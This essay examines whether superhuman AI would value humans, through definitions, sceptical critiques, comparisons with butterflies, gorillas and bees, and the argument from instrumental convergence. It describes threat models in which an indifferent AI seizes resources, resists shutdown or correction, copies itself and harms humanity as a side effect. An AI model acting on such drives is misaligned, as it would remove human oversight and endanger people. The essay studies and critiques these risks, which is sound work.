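# Superhuman machine intelligence as a risk to humanity: would humans still matter to it?

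## What superhuman machine intelligence means and how large the gap could be

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in virtually every field. Nobody has built one, but some AI researchers and heads of AI companies expect one within years, and some of them fear that it would give humans no more weight than humans give butterflies. Whether humans would matter to it depends partly on its goals and partly on how far its intelligence could exceed human intelligence.

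The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which he wrote in the 1990s, defines superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including science, wisdom and social skills. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* similarly describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" across nearly all the domains people care about. Neither definition specifies what the intellect is made of, so a biologically enhanced person could qualify in principle. In two blog posts in 2015, Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, used the narrower term "superhuman machine intelligence", which covers only intelligence that runs on computers. He avoided the word "artificial" because to him it suggested something not real or not very good.

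Arguments about such machines often distinguish final goals from instrumental goals. A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal, as a person might save money to buy a house. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different final goals make the same instrumental goals useful, such as survival and acquiring resources.

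Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior fit what people want or what is good for them. Indifference means giving human welfare no weight, positive or negative, as a final goal. In 2015, Altman worried more about indifference than malice.

### From Good to Altman

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability at all, they would be fairly likely to get an ultraintelligent one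 by spending twice as much.

He favoured building the machine, and wrote in his opening sentence that human survival depends on building it early. But he added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, and he showed the same doubt when he estimated its value. He took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100 billion pounds to the world, and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much. He also noted that its value could be negative, since the human race might become redundant.

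In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought Good had left out the disturbing part. He argued that a machine like Good's would be no more a tool of humanity than people are tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He called its arrival the Singularity because he expected human models of the future to stop working then, and he said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

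Bostrom developed these speculations into a long argument in his 2014 book, which Altman recommended the next year as the best thing he had seen on the topic. Altman called the development of superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He thanked Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, among others for reading drafts. Altman and Amodei, now two of the people closest to building such a machine, were discussing its dangers before either ran an AI company.

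### Speed, scale and quality

Bostrom's book distinguishes three meanings of "more intelligent" (summarized in a reading group's notes, *Superintelligence 5*). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do, however long they take.

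Speed is the easiest advantage to picture. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. That ratio overstates the advantage in thinking, because billions of neurons work at once. Good noted that no computer of his day came close to the brain in this respect. Vinge used a factor of a million as an illustration. A mind with that advantage would do a year's thinking in about half a minute.

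An artificial intellect can be scaled up by copying it. Bostrom observes that this is easy to do and that each copy can start work with everything its predecessors learned, which no human child can do. But adding minds helps less than adding speed. One person working ten times faster finds a fact in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching side by side may find it only a little sooner than one would. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, commenter Phil Goetz reported an unpublished count in which significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy problems. Either way, a thousand times more researchers did not produce a thousand times more discoveries, and a thousand times more copies of a machine might not either.

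Quality is the hardest to define and probably matters most. Vinge illustrated the difference by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed and asking whether a thousand years of living as a dog would add up to any human insight. He called a merely fast mind "weak" superhumanity. "Strong" superhumanity would need a better mind, and he admitted that it was hard to say what that would be like. In Bostrom's view, each of the three kinds could eventually produce the others, since a fast mind, or a large number of ordinary ones, could work on designing a better one.

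### Three sizes of gap

Arguments about how a superintelligence would treat people often slide between very different distances, so it helps to give the distances names.

The smallest gap is the expert gap, where a system is better than the best human expert in every field, but people could still understand its work. They might need years of study or help from other AI systems, but they could contribute usefully to decisions.

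At the civilisation gap, a system is more capable than all of humanity working together. Bostrom's own scale includes this point. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes him describing a machine that reaches the human baseline, later equals humanity's combined intellectual capability, and finally attains "strong superintelligence" far beyond that. The distance between the first two stages is easy to underrate. In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk on his site Idle Words, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski pointed out that if Intel's best chip designers were stuck on a desert island, they would need centuries to make microchips again. Much of what people call human intelligence sits in factories, libraries and institutions. A machine could therefore outdo every living expert and still be weaker than the civilisation around it, at least until there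 were a great many copies of it.

The butterfly comparison suggests an insect gap, in which a system is as far above humans as humans are above insects. People could not understand what such a system was doing even if it tried to explain. Speed and copying might be enough to produce the civilisation gap. But if Vinge is right to doubt that a dog's mind would gain human insight by running faster, they could produce the insect gap only by first leading to a better kind of mind.

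In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, considers whether there is any reason to expect a gap that large. He spends most of the chapter imagining humans in the service of ants, then asks whether researchers who worry about AI really have anything so extreme in mind.

The gap between AI and human intelligence could be small if human minds are near a local maximum, meaning a design that no modest change improves. An AI built along similar lines would then end up only somewhat better. Conitzer finds this implausible given how recently humans appeared. Altman also noted in his 2015 posts that human brains do not look very different from chimpanzee brains, yet produce wildly different abilities. If a small change in design made that much difference, there is no obvious reason for the gains to stop at the present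 human level.

A second version of the low-ceiling argument is more plausible, and Conitzer takes it more seriously. It holds that people can keep extending what they understand through language and culture, now with help from AI, so perhaps humans are not stuck at any level. This would rule out a gap as large as the one between humans and insects only if nothing important lies permanently beyond the human brain. Conitzer does not see how anyone could be confident of that. He offers quantum physics as a hint to the contrary, since people still lack a good intuitive understanding of it after a century of work.

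The example seems weaker than he suggests. Physicists who lack an intuition for the theory still calculate with it and build working devices based on it, while ants have no comparable way to work with what they cannot grasp. If humans could check a machine's plan without being able to picture it, they would be in the physicists' position, which is much better than the ants'.

Conitzer thinks an AI with uneven abilities is more realistic than a low ceiling on AI ability. Such an AI might be vastly better than people at engineering, or much faster, yet worse in other ways, and still do terrible damage. His example is a system that releases an organism lethal to everyone, although it could not devise a new scientific theory or keep itself running for more than a year. He also considers an AI that only imitates people and has shallow understanding, but is dangerous because it is fast and exists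 in such large quantities. Neither case requires a gap between AI and humans as large as the one between humans and insects. But an AI of modest ability might be able to build a far more powerful one, and the gap could then be that large.

Nobody has shown whether the insect gap is reachable, so an argument about humanity's prospects is on this point more secure if it assumes only the expert gap.

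### Kelly: intelligence is not one scale

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that minds cannot be ranked on a single scale, with insects at the bottom, humans some way up and machines climbing past them. He asks the reader to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, and says no science supports any such order. Squirrels remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do, but they are poor at much else. Kelly sees minds as bundles of many abilities and argues that engineering forces trade-offs among them, so no machine will be best at everything. He therefore considers "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase. He expects hundreds of new kinds of thinking, most of them alien to people and none godlike.

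The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are very many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to weight them, so any single score reflects the choices of whoever built the scale. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others, sometimes within the same field.

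The record of late 2026 looks much as they would predict. In September, as QbitAI (September 2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark on which the best score had been about 5% in July 2025. On November 23 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the famous P versus NP problem, which had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson (November 2026) discussed the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. On December 2 Anthropic posted a paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026), in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

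For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own office. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, stopped at first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

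This is one organisation's work, judged by its own standard, and the successes and failures do not all come from the same systems, since an unreleased model found the invariant subspace result. Still, Epoch's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that public models have already crossed the expert gap. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would warn against concluding that a system lacks broad ability because it fails strangely, or that it has broad ability because it does spectacularly well at one kind of task.

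Kelly is probably right that intelligence is not one quantity, but this protects humans less than he supposes. Even if a mind has many separate abilities, it can exceed another mind in all the ones that decide who gets their way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, made this reply to a similar objection in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). Whatever makes people better than mice at building submarines, particle accelerators and medicines evolved for other purposes, and the brain has no separate module for marine engineering. Some abilities are more general than others, and the general ones help with planning and invention, which help with winning conflicts in a way that a squirrel's memory for acorns does not.

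Kelly also asks what evidence there is that the limit of intelligence "is not us". Cegłowski, a fellow sceptic, makes the good point that a cheetah might seem as fast as anything could be until one sees a motorcycle, which evolution could not produce directly. He adds that the limit might be twice human intelligence or sixty thousand times it, and that nobody knows how to find out.

Kelly also says that a mind closely resembling a human one would need to run on something like brain tissue, so it would be cheaper to make a human. Good had responded to nearly the same argument, made on British television in 1962. He said that nobody would want a machine with only ordinary human ability, but that the extra cost of exceeding that ability might be small. In 2017 Kelly could find no sign that AI's performance, as opposed to spending on it, was rising fast. The rise from 5% to 97.6% in fourteen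 months is such a sign, on one narrow measure.

Kelly's best objection is to "thinkism", his term for the belief that progress lacks only thinking power. Cells grow at their own pace, and physicists without a collider learn nothing new about particles, however clever they are. The 2026 victories in mathematics don't weaken this objection, because mathematics is the field where thought alone comes closest to being enough. A machine that proves theorems overnight may still have to wait months for a laboratory result. The objection is a reason to expect slower progress, though, and Kelly accepts that AI would speed up discovery considerably. He also admits that he could be wrong and puts the chance of a superhuman AI above zero.

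### Cegłowski: brains do not work like that

Cegłowski concedes more at the outset than Kelly does. He accepts Bostrom's premises that minds arise from ordinary physics, that many kinds of mind are possible and that computers have room to improve. But he attacks the idea of runaway self-improvement, parodying it with a joke-telling robot that improves itself over a weekend until it is tens of thousands of times funnier than any human, and everyone who hears it dies laughing.

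His objections concern how minds improve. A surgeon cannot find the part of the brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it and repeat until it is perfect, because everything in a brain connects to everything else, and artificial networks seem to be similar. In 2016, AI was succeeding by training fairly simple networks on enormous amounts of data. The trained networks were opaque, and there was no obvious way to adjust them except by training on more data. He also argues that intelligent creatures need a long childhood, so an AI would have to learn from people and the world at their pace, perhaps for decades.

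Trained networks are still largely opaque, so he was right about that. But self-improvement has turned out not to require a system to edit its own network. On November 5, 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported that the pace at which Anthropic's models were improving had roughly doubled since late 2025, and attributed most of the change to AI agents that help with the research. Those agents work on the next model from outside, much as a human researcher would. Each machine doesn't need its own childhood either, since developers can train a system once and copy it. A pace that doubles in about a year is startling, but it gives people far more time to react than the researchers had in the parody, where the explosion took a weekend.

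### Newport: no known route

The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) wrote *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* in September, after Anthropic employees had said publicly that the AI they were building could kill billions of people. He replied that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible, and that scaling up large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will not be nearly enough. The labs say their models will work out the remaining steps by programming better versions of themselves. Newport considers this a trope from the 1960s and links to Good's paper to show its age. He does expect the labs to cause harm, mostly through reckless experiments that end in hacking incidents.

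In another post, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport said that the best coding models struggled to produce programs much beyond basic demonstrations, and that he would start worrying about enclosures for a Tyrannosaurus once someone was close to cloning dinosaurs. If METR is right about Anthropic, the remark about coding no longer describes the leading labs. The age of Good's idea is not an objection to it either. Unlike in the 1960s, there are now measurements of AI speeding up AI research.

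Forecasters have moved their dates much earlier as a result. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, and gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to *'I was seriously wrong'* (Nextgov/FCW, November 2026). Past forecasts have erred in both directions. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before the year 2000. More recently, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that nearly everybody had underestimated AI.

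Newport still has a strong point that nobody has published a design for a superintelligence, and that outsiders cannot check the best evidence that the labs are on a path to one. Both forecasting groups changed their dates in response to the same METR report, so their agreement counts for less than two independent judgements would. Anthropic had much of that report redacted. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, while the computer scientist Ramez Naam called METR's conclusions too hard to verify. It seems fair to treat machines that beat top experts as a real possibility within a few years, with wide uncertainty about the date. But we can infer very little from that forecast about whether a machine could ever be as far beyond people as people are beyond insects.

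## What the comparison with butterflies and other animals shows

Many people enjoy butterflies, and some plant gardens to attract them. But people also plough up meadows where butterflies live, and a planner who learns that some live along the route of a new road will usually build it anyway. The comparison suggests that a superintelligence could treat humans the same way. It might have nothing against them, and even like having them around, but still carry out projects that destroy what they need to live.

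The comparison combines two claims. The first, about power, is that the fate of the less intelligent party depends on what the more intelligent party wants. The second, about treatment, is that the more intelligent party will want other things more than the welfare of the less intelligent one. The first can be true without the second, since humans could end up dependent on machines that treated them very well.

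### A family of comparisons

Writers have compared humans living with superhuman machines to many other animals, and the comparisons imply quite different fates. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler wrote to a New Zealand newspaper that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and that people would probably be better off. In a 1987 interview, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, also imagined humans as the robots' dogs and said he was rooting for the machines. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that, with luck, machines might decide to keep people as pets.

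A pet matters to its owner, who feeds it and pays the vet. The owner also decides where it lives, whether it breeds and often when it dies. People in that position might be comfortable, but many researchers would still call their situation an existential catastrophe, a term that covers both human extinction and a permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future.

Stephen Hawking made the comparison without the affection in 2015, describing someone who has nothing against ants but runs a hydroelectric project that will flood an anthill. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) uses a similar example, an anthill in the path of a motorway, and adds that the wider the intelligence gap, the more indifferent the superior beings may be.

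Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, came closest to the butterfly comparison in interviews for the documentary *iHuman*, filmed between 2016 and 2019 according to the Lifeboat Foundation. He said humans love animals, but when people want a highway between two cities, "we are not asking the animals for permission". He expected AI systems that are truly autonomous and act on their own behalf to treat people the same way by default.

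*Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that gorillas have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". He calls this the gorilla problem. Unlike the anthill comparison, it leaves open whether the stronger party is kind. The number of mountain gorillas rose from roughly 600 in the late 1980s to more than 1,000 by 2018, because rangers guarded them and tourists paid to see them. Their recovery depended on human decisions as much as their earlier decline did.

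The historian Yuval Noah Harari has suggested that how people treat less intelligent animals may show how superhuman beings might treat people. Chickens, like other livestock, are useful to humans, which has kept them in existence without making their lives good. More than 20 billion are alive at any moment, but most live short lives in crowded sheds.

People destroy meadows without being afraid of the butterflies that live there, and a superintelligence could likewise harm people without fearing them. Some sceptics use the same comparison to argue that a superintelligence would have no reason to attack people, because it would fear them even less than people fear being overrun by butterflies. They may be right, but their argument only addresses harm motivated by fear.

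### What happens to real butterflies

Butterflies are the most surveyed insects, so researchers can check how a liked but powerless group of animals fares. *Rapid butterfly declines across the United States during the 21st century* (Edwards et al., 2025, *Science*) combined more than 76,000 surveys from 35 monitoring programmes across the contiguous United States, covering 12.6 million individual butterflies. Between 2000 and 2020, total abundance fell by 22% across the 554 species recorded. Thirteen times as many species declined as increased.

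A fall of 22% in twenty years is about 1.2% a year. A gardener might not notice it, but at that rate the number of butterflies would halve in about 56 years. Edwards and colleagues found that two-thirds of the species studied fell by more than 10%, and that butterflies declined in almost all major regions.

Butterfly counts do not show what caused the decline. But a recovery would probably first require habitat restoration, help for particular species and lower pesticide use, which suggests that farming and other land use are a large part of the problem. Few of the people responsible wanted this to happen. Many of the records came from citizen-science programmes, so people who cared enough to count butterflies helped to document their decline.

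The monarch is a harder test of the comparison because it is probably the best-loved insect in North America. Every autumn, eastern monarchs fly from the northern United States and southern Canada to a few mountain forests in Mexico, where they cluster in the trees. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Endangered Species Act Protection for Monarch Butterfly Delayed Until 2030* (2026) reports that eastern monarchs have declined by more than 80% since the 1990s. Last winter they covered 7.24 acres of forest, less than half the 15 acres that scientists consider the minimum for safety. The western population, which winters mostly on the Californian coast, has fallen by more than 95% since the 1980s, to fewer than 12,260 butterflies. A federal assessment put the chance of extinction within 60 years at up to 74% for the eastern monarchs and up to 99% for the western ones.

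The causes resemble Sutskever's highway, in that people harm the butterflies while pursuing other goals. Monarch caterpillars eat only milkweed, and farmers eliminated much of it when they sprayed glyphosate to clear weeds from fields of corn and soybeans engineered to survive the herbicide. Drivers kill millions of monarchs a year without meaning to. In Mexico, growers clear forest near the wintering sites to plant avocados, many of them for American buyers.

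People have also tried to help. In 2014 the Center, two other conservation groups and the monarch scientist Lincoln Brower petitioned the US government to protect the species. The government put it on a waiting list in 2020 and, after the groups sued, proposed in 2024 to classify it as threatened. The government missed the December 2025 deadline for a final decision, and the groups sued again. In September 2026 the Fish and Wildlife Service agreed to decide by June 6, 2030, nearly sixteen years after the petition.

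Even a favourable decision may not help the monarch much at first. In July 2026 the Interior Department cancelled the rule that automatically protected species classed as threatened (ABC News, *US cancels automatic protections for imperiled animals as critics warn of extinctions*, 2026), so officials may have to write a separate rule for the monarch and keep it in force. The Center is a campaign group and was a party to both lawsuits, so its account is not neutral, but *Struggling monarch butterflies won't get federal protections until at least 2030* (Galatas, 2026) gives the same 80% decline and the same delay.

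The premise about butterflies is true, except that people are not wholly indifferent to monarchs. They care enough to produce gardens, petitions and a court-backed deadline, but they almost always choose a cheaper crop or a faster journey when it conflicts with the monarch's survival. Nobody has to decide to get rid of monarchs, because the damage adds up from millions of choices in which people hardly considered them.

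A machine's mild goodwill might not be enough to protect humans. But the monarch butterfly still exists after decades of decline. Being a low priority leads to extinction only if the stronger party's projects take nearly everything the weaker one needs, and people have so far left some of the milkweed that monarchs depend on. How much a machine would leave for humans depends on its goals, which we cannot learn from data about butterflies.

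Another reason for caution about the parallel is that monarchs are in trouble partly because no single person is in charge. A farmer in Iowa doesn't see the forest in Mexico, and the official who does see it can't tell the farmer what to spray. A single superintelligence might have a much better view of what its projects did to people. If it let them die out anyway, it would be because it wasn't concerned about them.

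### The argument from power

Written out, the comparison becomes an argument with five steps:

1. Humans are far more intelligent than butterflies.
2. Because of this, what happens to butterflies depends on human priorities.
3. Superintelligent machines would be far more intelligent than humans.
4. Therefore, what happens to humans would depend on the machines' priorities.
5. Humans would rank as low among those priorities as butterflies rank among human ones.

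Kelly's objection to ranking minds on one scale does not defeat the first step, because the argument depends only on the abilities that determine who gets their way.

The "because" in the second step is more doubtful. Chimpanzees are also far more intelligent than ants, and they eat ants, but the survival of ants has never depended on what chimpanzees want. Evidently, a large lead in intelligence isn't enough to put one species in charge of another. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that a single human without help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. People dominate the planet because they live in groups that build up knowledge and tools over many generations.

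This opens a gap in the argument. Perhaps what matters is crossing a threshold into language and technology. Humans crossed it long ago, so a cleverer machine would have no comparable leap left to make. Carlsmith replies that machines could form groups and develop technology as well, and that doing so more effectively than humans is part of what would make them formidable. The reply seems right to me as far as it goes—

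a shared threshold is little protection against a rival whose tools improve much faster than one's own.

In his Idle Words talk, Cegłowski describes animals that defeated cleverer opponents. Hawking could have modelled his cat's behaviour in detail and still had no way of getting an unwilling cat into its carrier. In 1932 the Australian army used machine guns against emus to protect crops, but the birds scattered and most got away. The emus' success did not last, because the authorities went back to paying bounties, and hunters claimed about 57,000 of them in six months of 1934. The cat is the better example, because it shows that intelligence has no effect without some means of acting. A machine that could act only through people who were free to refuse would be in Hawking's position, but only while they did refuse and it had no robots or money of its own.

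*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) also questions the link between intelligence and success, arguing that intelligence may be a poor long-term strategy. Horseshoe crabs have lasted 450 million years and survived four mass extinctions, while general intelligence has quickly given humans the means to destroy themselves. The argument could well be true, but it doesn't protect the crabs from humans, since drug companies now catch and bleed them to test vaccines for contamination. A species can hold power over others and still be heading for disaster. If machines turned out to be equally unstable, that would be a further risk to the humans who depended on them.

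The choice of animal matters most for the third step, that machines would be far more intelligent than humans. A gap as large as the one between humans and butterflies may be impossible. The gorilla comparison requires a much smaller gap and supports the claim about power just as well, since gorillas are clever animals but have no control over what happens to their forests. It is therefore the stronger argument, although butterflies make the absence of ill will easier to picture.

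### How humans differ from butterflies

Carlsmith calls the comparison "suggestive, but far from airtight". Its main weakness, in his view, is that chimpanzees did nothing on purpose to steer human evolution, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build and train AI systems. Russell concedes in passing that the gorillas' ancestors produced the human line by accident.

But developers do not directly choose an AI's goals when they build it. They set up a training process and see what it produces. Sutskever himself has compared this to evolution, in which a simple rule produces results too complex to understand. Fortune reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, likens AI to a tiger cub. Whoever raises a cub has a great deal of influence over it while it is small. Bostrom's 2014 book opens with a similar comparison, a fable in which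 sparrows plan to raise an owl chick as their servant and put off working out how to tame it.

Critics of the fable reply that parties with different goals usually end up cooperating, avoiding each other or being indifferent to each other, without catastrophe. This may be true when the parties have comparable power. But corn farmers have far more power than monarch butterflies, and their indifference has harmed the butterflies.

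Dogs are the hopeful case because people turned wolves into animals that mostly like and obey them, which shows that a maker can shape another creature's motives. But breeders had thousands of years, and throughout that time they were stronger than the animals and could get rid of any that bit. Even with these advantages, they did not make every dog safe. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) rejects the idea that a good upbringing would guarantee safe AI, because some dogs and humans from domesticating environments have still been dangerous.

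The fourth step is therefore conditional, because humans are the builders. According to *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, the gorilla problem would arise if a system were at least as smart as the smartest human in every domain, had a goal that conflicted with what almost everyone wants, and resisted both correction and shutdown. Unlike gorillas, people have a chance to prevent this, but the comparison is no evidence about whether they will.

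Another difference is that people, unlike butterflies, can tell a machine in detail what they need. This would help a great deal if the machine wanted to help and only lacked information, but much less if it had other priorities, because understanding a request is not a reason to grant it. People understand that a pig in a slaughterhouse wants to get out, and they slaughter it anyway. Language also lets the machine influence people by persuading them or lying to them, which humans can't do with butterflies.

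Another difference is that AI models learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, whereas humans did not learn to think from butterflies. Knowing a lot about people would not necessarily make a machine care about them, since the chemists who design insecticides know a lot about insects' nerves. But a model that learns to continue human writing also learns to reproduce human reasoning, including moral reasoning, and this could affect what it aims at. This is probably the difference that most weakens the forecast that such a machine would be indifferent to people. However, the same writing records how people treat weaker animals, and a machine that adopted those habits might treat people the same way.

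People can also act together to pass laws, agree on limits or decline to build a machine at all, whereas gorillas had no say in whether humans evolved. This advantage is greatest before a superintelligence exists and may shrink quickly afterwards. The monarch's sixteen-year wait shows that human coordination can be slow, although people would presumably try harder if their own survival were at stake.

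Many insects, including butterflies, breed fast enough for a few survivors to start a population again once conditions improve. A few surviving humans would find it much harder to restore a civilisation, because humans take decades to raise a generation and nearly all of them rely on farms, power and clean water.

### Bees, pigs and the missing forecast

The weakest step in the argument is the last, which claims that humans would matter as little to machines as butterflies do to people. People are far more intelligent than any insect, yet they do not treat all insects the same way. They tried for decades to wipe out the screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat living cattle. But beekeepers feed their honeybees, treat them for parasites and drive them across the United States to pollinate almond trees. Perhaps a machine would treat humans more like bees than butterflies, because humans could do something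 it needed.

The bee objection is a fair reply to anyone who says that a less intelligent creature must be worthless to a more intelligent one. But people protect bees mainly for their pollination. A grower who rents hives for the almond blossom has no similar reason to pay for the many wild bees that contribute nothing to the crop, and a cheaper way of pollinating almonds would put the rented hives at risk too. In the same way, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, as tractors and cars took over their work. Most of the remaining horses are kept because some people enjoy having them.

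Bees depend on human decisions no less than butterflies do. If people relied on their future usefulness to machines for protection, they would be counting on the machines to keep needing them. The example of bees can't show whether the machines would, because that depends on economics.

Concern for other species does not shrink steadily as the intelligence gap widens, although *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* suggests it might. Pigs are far closer to humans in intelligence than monarch butterflies are, and probably about as clever as dogs. Yet people slaughter more than a billion pigs a year, keep dogs as pets and sue the government on behalf of monarchs. They treat these animals differently because of taste, custom and use. If the size of the gap doesn't predict how people treat other species, it is a poor guide to how a machine would treat humans.

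Humans are also the stronger species in all the animal comparisons, so dogs, ants, gorillas, chickens and butterflies together give only one example of how a stronger mind behaves. Humans are social primates who evolved to care for infants, which probably explains some of their affection for animals with big eyes and soft fur. They also evolved to eat meat. A machine would have neither of these evolved tendencies, except for whatever it absorbed from human writing.

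*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* quotes a related objection from the science writer Michael Shermer, who says that most prophecies of AI doom rest on a "false analogy between human nature and computer nature", since humans have emotions and computers do not. This is a fair objection to stories of machines that hate people or crave power, but it is weaker against the butterfly comparison, because a builder doesn't need to feel anything about butterflies to pave over a meadow. The survey replies that a mind with a very different design would be highly unpredictable and so a greater cause for concern. That is reasonable, but if machine minds are too different from human ones to predict, then the way humans treat butterflies can't show that machines would be indifferent to people, any more than the way humans treat dogs can show that machines would be fond of them.

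The comparison still supports a conditional claim about power. If machines surpass people in the abilities that decide conflicts, and people have lost the means to correct them or shut them down, humanity's future will depend on the machines' goals, as gorillas' future depends on people's. Carlsmith draws roughly this lesson when he says that chimpanzees would have been wise to take care before building humans. The comparison gives people a reason to find out what a machine's goals would be before their future depends on them, but it cannot show what those goals are.

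## Why a system indifferent to humans could destroy them

According to the argument from indifference, almost any goal would lead a sufficiently capable machine to displace people, unless the goal itself gave them some protection. The argument is meant to apply even if nobody knows what the machine's goals would be.

In 2015, Altman compared this indifference to the way people wash their hands to stop germs from getting in the way of their plans, not out of ill will. He thought the more probable danger was a machine that "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes people out while pursuing some other goal. He wrote that most goals could make use of resources humans now use, and that a goal such as self-preservation could clearly benefit from there being no humans.

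The argument has four premises. First, the machine's final goals give no weight to human welfare. Second, more matter, energy and security would help it achieve most such goals. Third, humans depend on some of that matter and energy, and could also interfere with the machine. Fourth, the machine can take the resources and stop the interference. If all four are true, the machine has a reason to displace humans, and nothing in its goals counts against doing so.

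### What a machine could gain by removing people

Two agents can come into conflict even when their goals are compatible. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes would satisfy both, but if each project might fail for lack of energy, the two people would compete for it. Humans need sunlight, land and water, so they compete in the same way with any project that can always use more of these resources.

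In 2023 Nate Soares of MIRI discussed why a machine with no interest in people would not leave them alone. He pointed out that living things are full of energy, which is why animals eat them. He estimated that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about as much energy as collecting ten days of sunlight there, though he said the figure was years old and from memory. That is little energy for a machine that could mine asteroids or build collectors around the Sun.

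Soares replied that an indifferent machine could harvest both the Sun and the biosphere. It would have reason to harvest living things as long as they yielded more energy than it took to collect them. It could also kill everyone without touching them by enclosing the Sun, which would freeze Earth.

In his post, Soares considers only a completely indifferent machine and does not argue that such indifference is likely. He says that getting a machine to care about people even a tiny bit would be almost as hard as solving alignment, but he points readers elsewhere for his reasons. A machine that cared slightly would have to weigh ten days of sunlight against the people, and its decision would depend on how much it would have to give up to spare them.

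MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to the institute's case, describes how people might die as a side effect of machine industry. If machines build equipment that builds more equipment, their industry grows exponentially, and its waste and heat could make Earth uninhabitable within a few months. Human civilisation uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If today's energy use doubled thirteen times, using a source other than that sunlight, it would release more heat than Earth now gets from the Sun. At one doubling a week, this would take three months. Nobody knows whether machines could double their industry that fast. At one doubling every two years, the same growth would take 26 years, which would give people much longer to notice and object.

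### Keeping options open

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its designers took special precautions. It would resist shutdown, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, even though nobody had programmed it to do so. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, quotes him as calling these drives "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom's similar list of convergent instrumental goals includes surviving and acquiring resources, as well as keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and developing better technology.

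A small decision problem shows how different final goals can lead to the same choice. Suppose a machine will get five offers, one a day: a greenhouse, a paint factory, a data centre, a steel mill and a telescope. It knows the list in advance. Each day it can either wait or take the offer, which ends the game. A machine that wants everything to be red should wait for the paint factory. One that wants more digits of pi should wait for the data centre, one that wants paperclips for the steel mill, and one that wants to map the stars for the telescope. All four therefore wait on the first day. Only a machine that likes the greenhouse best will take it.

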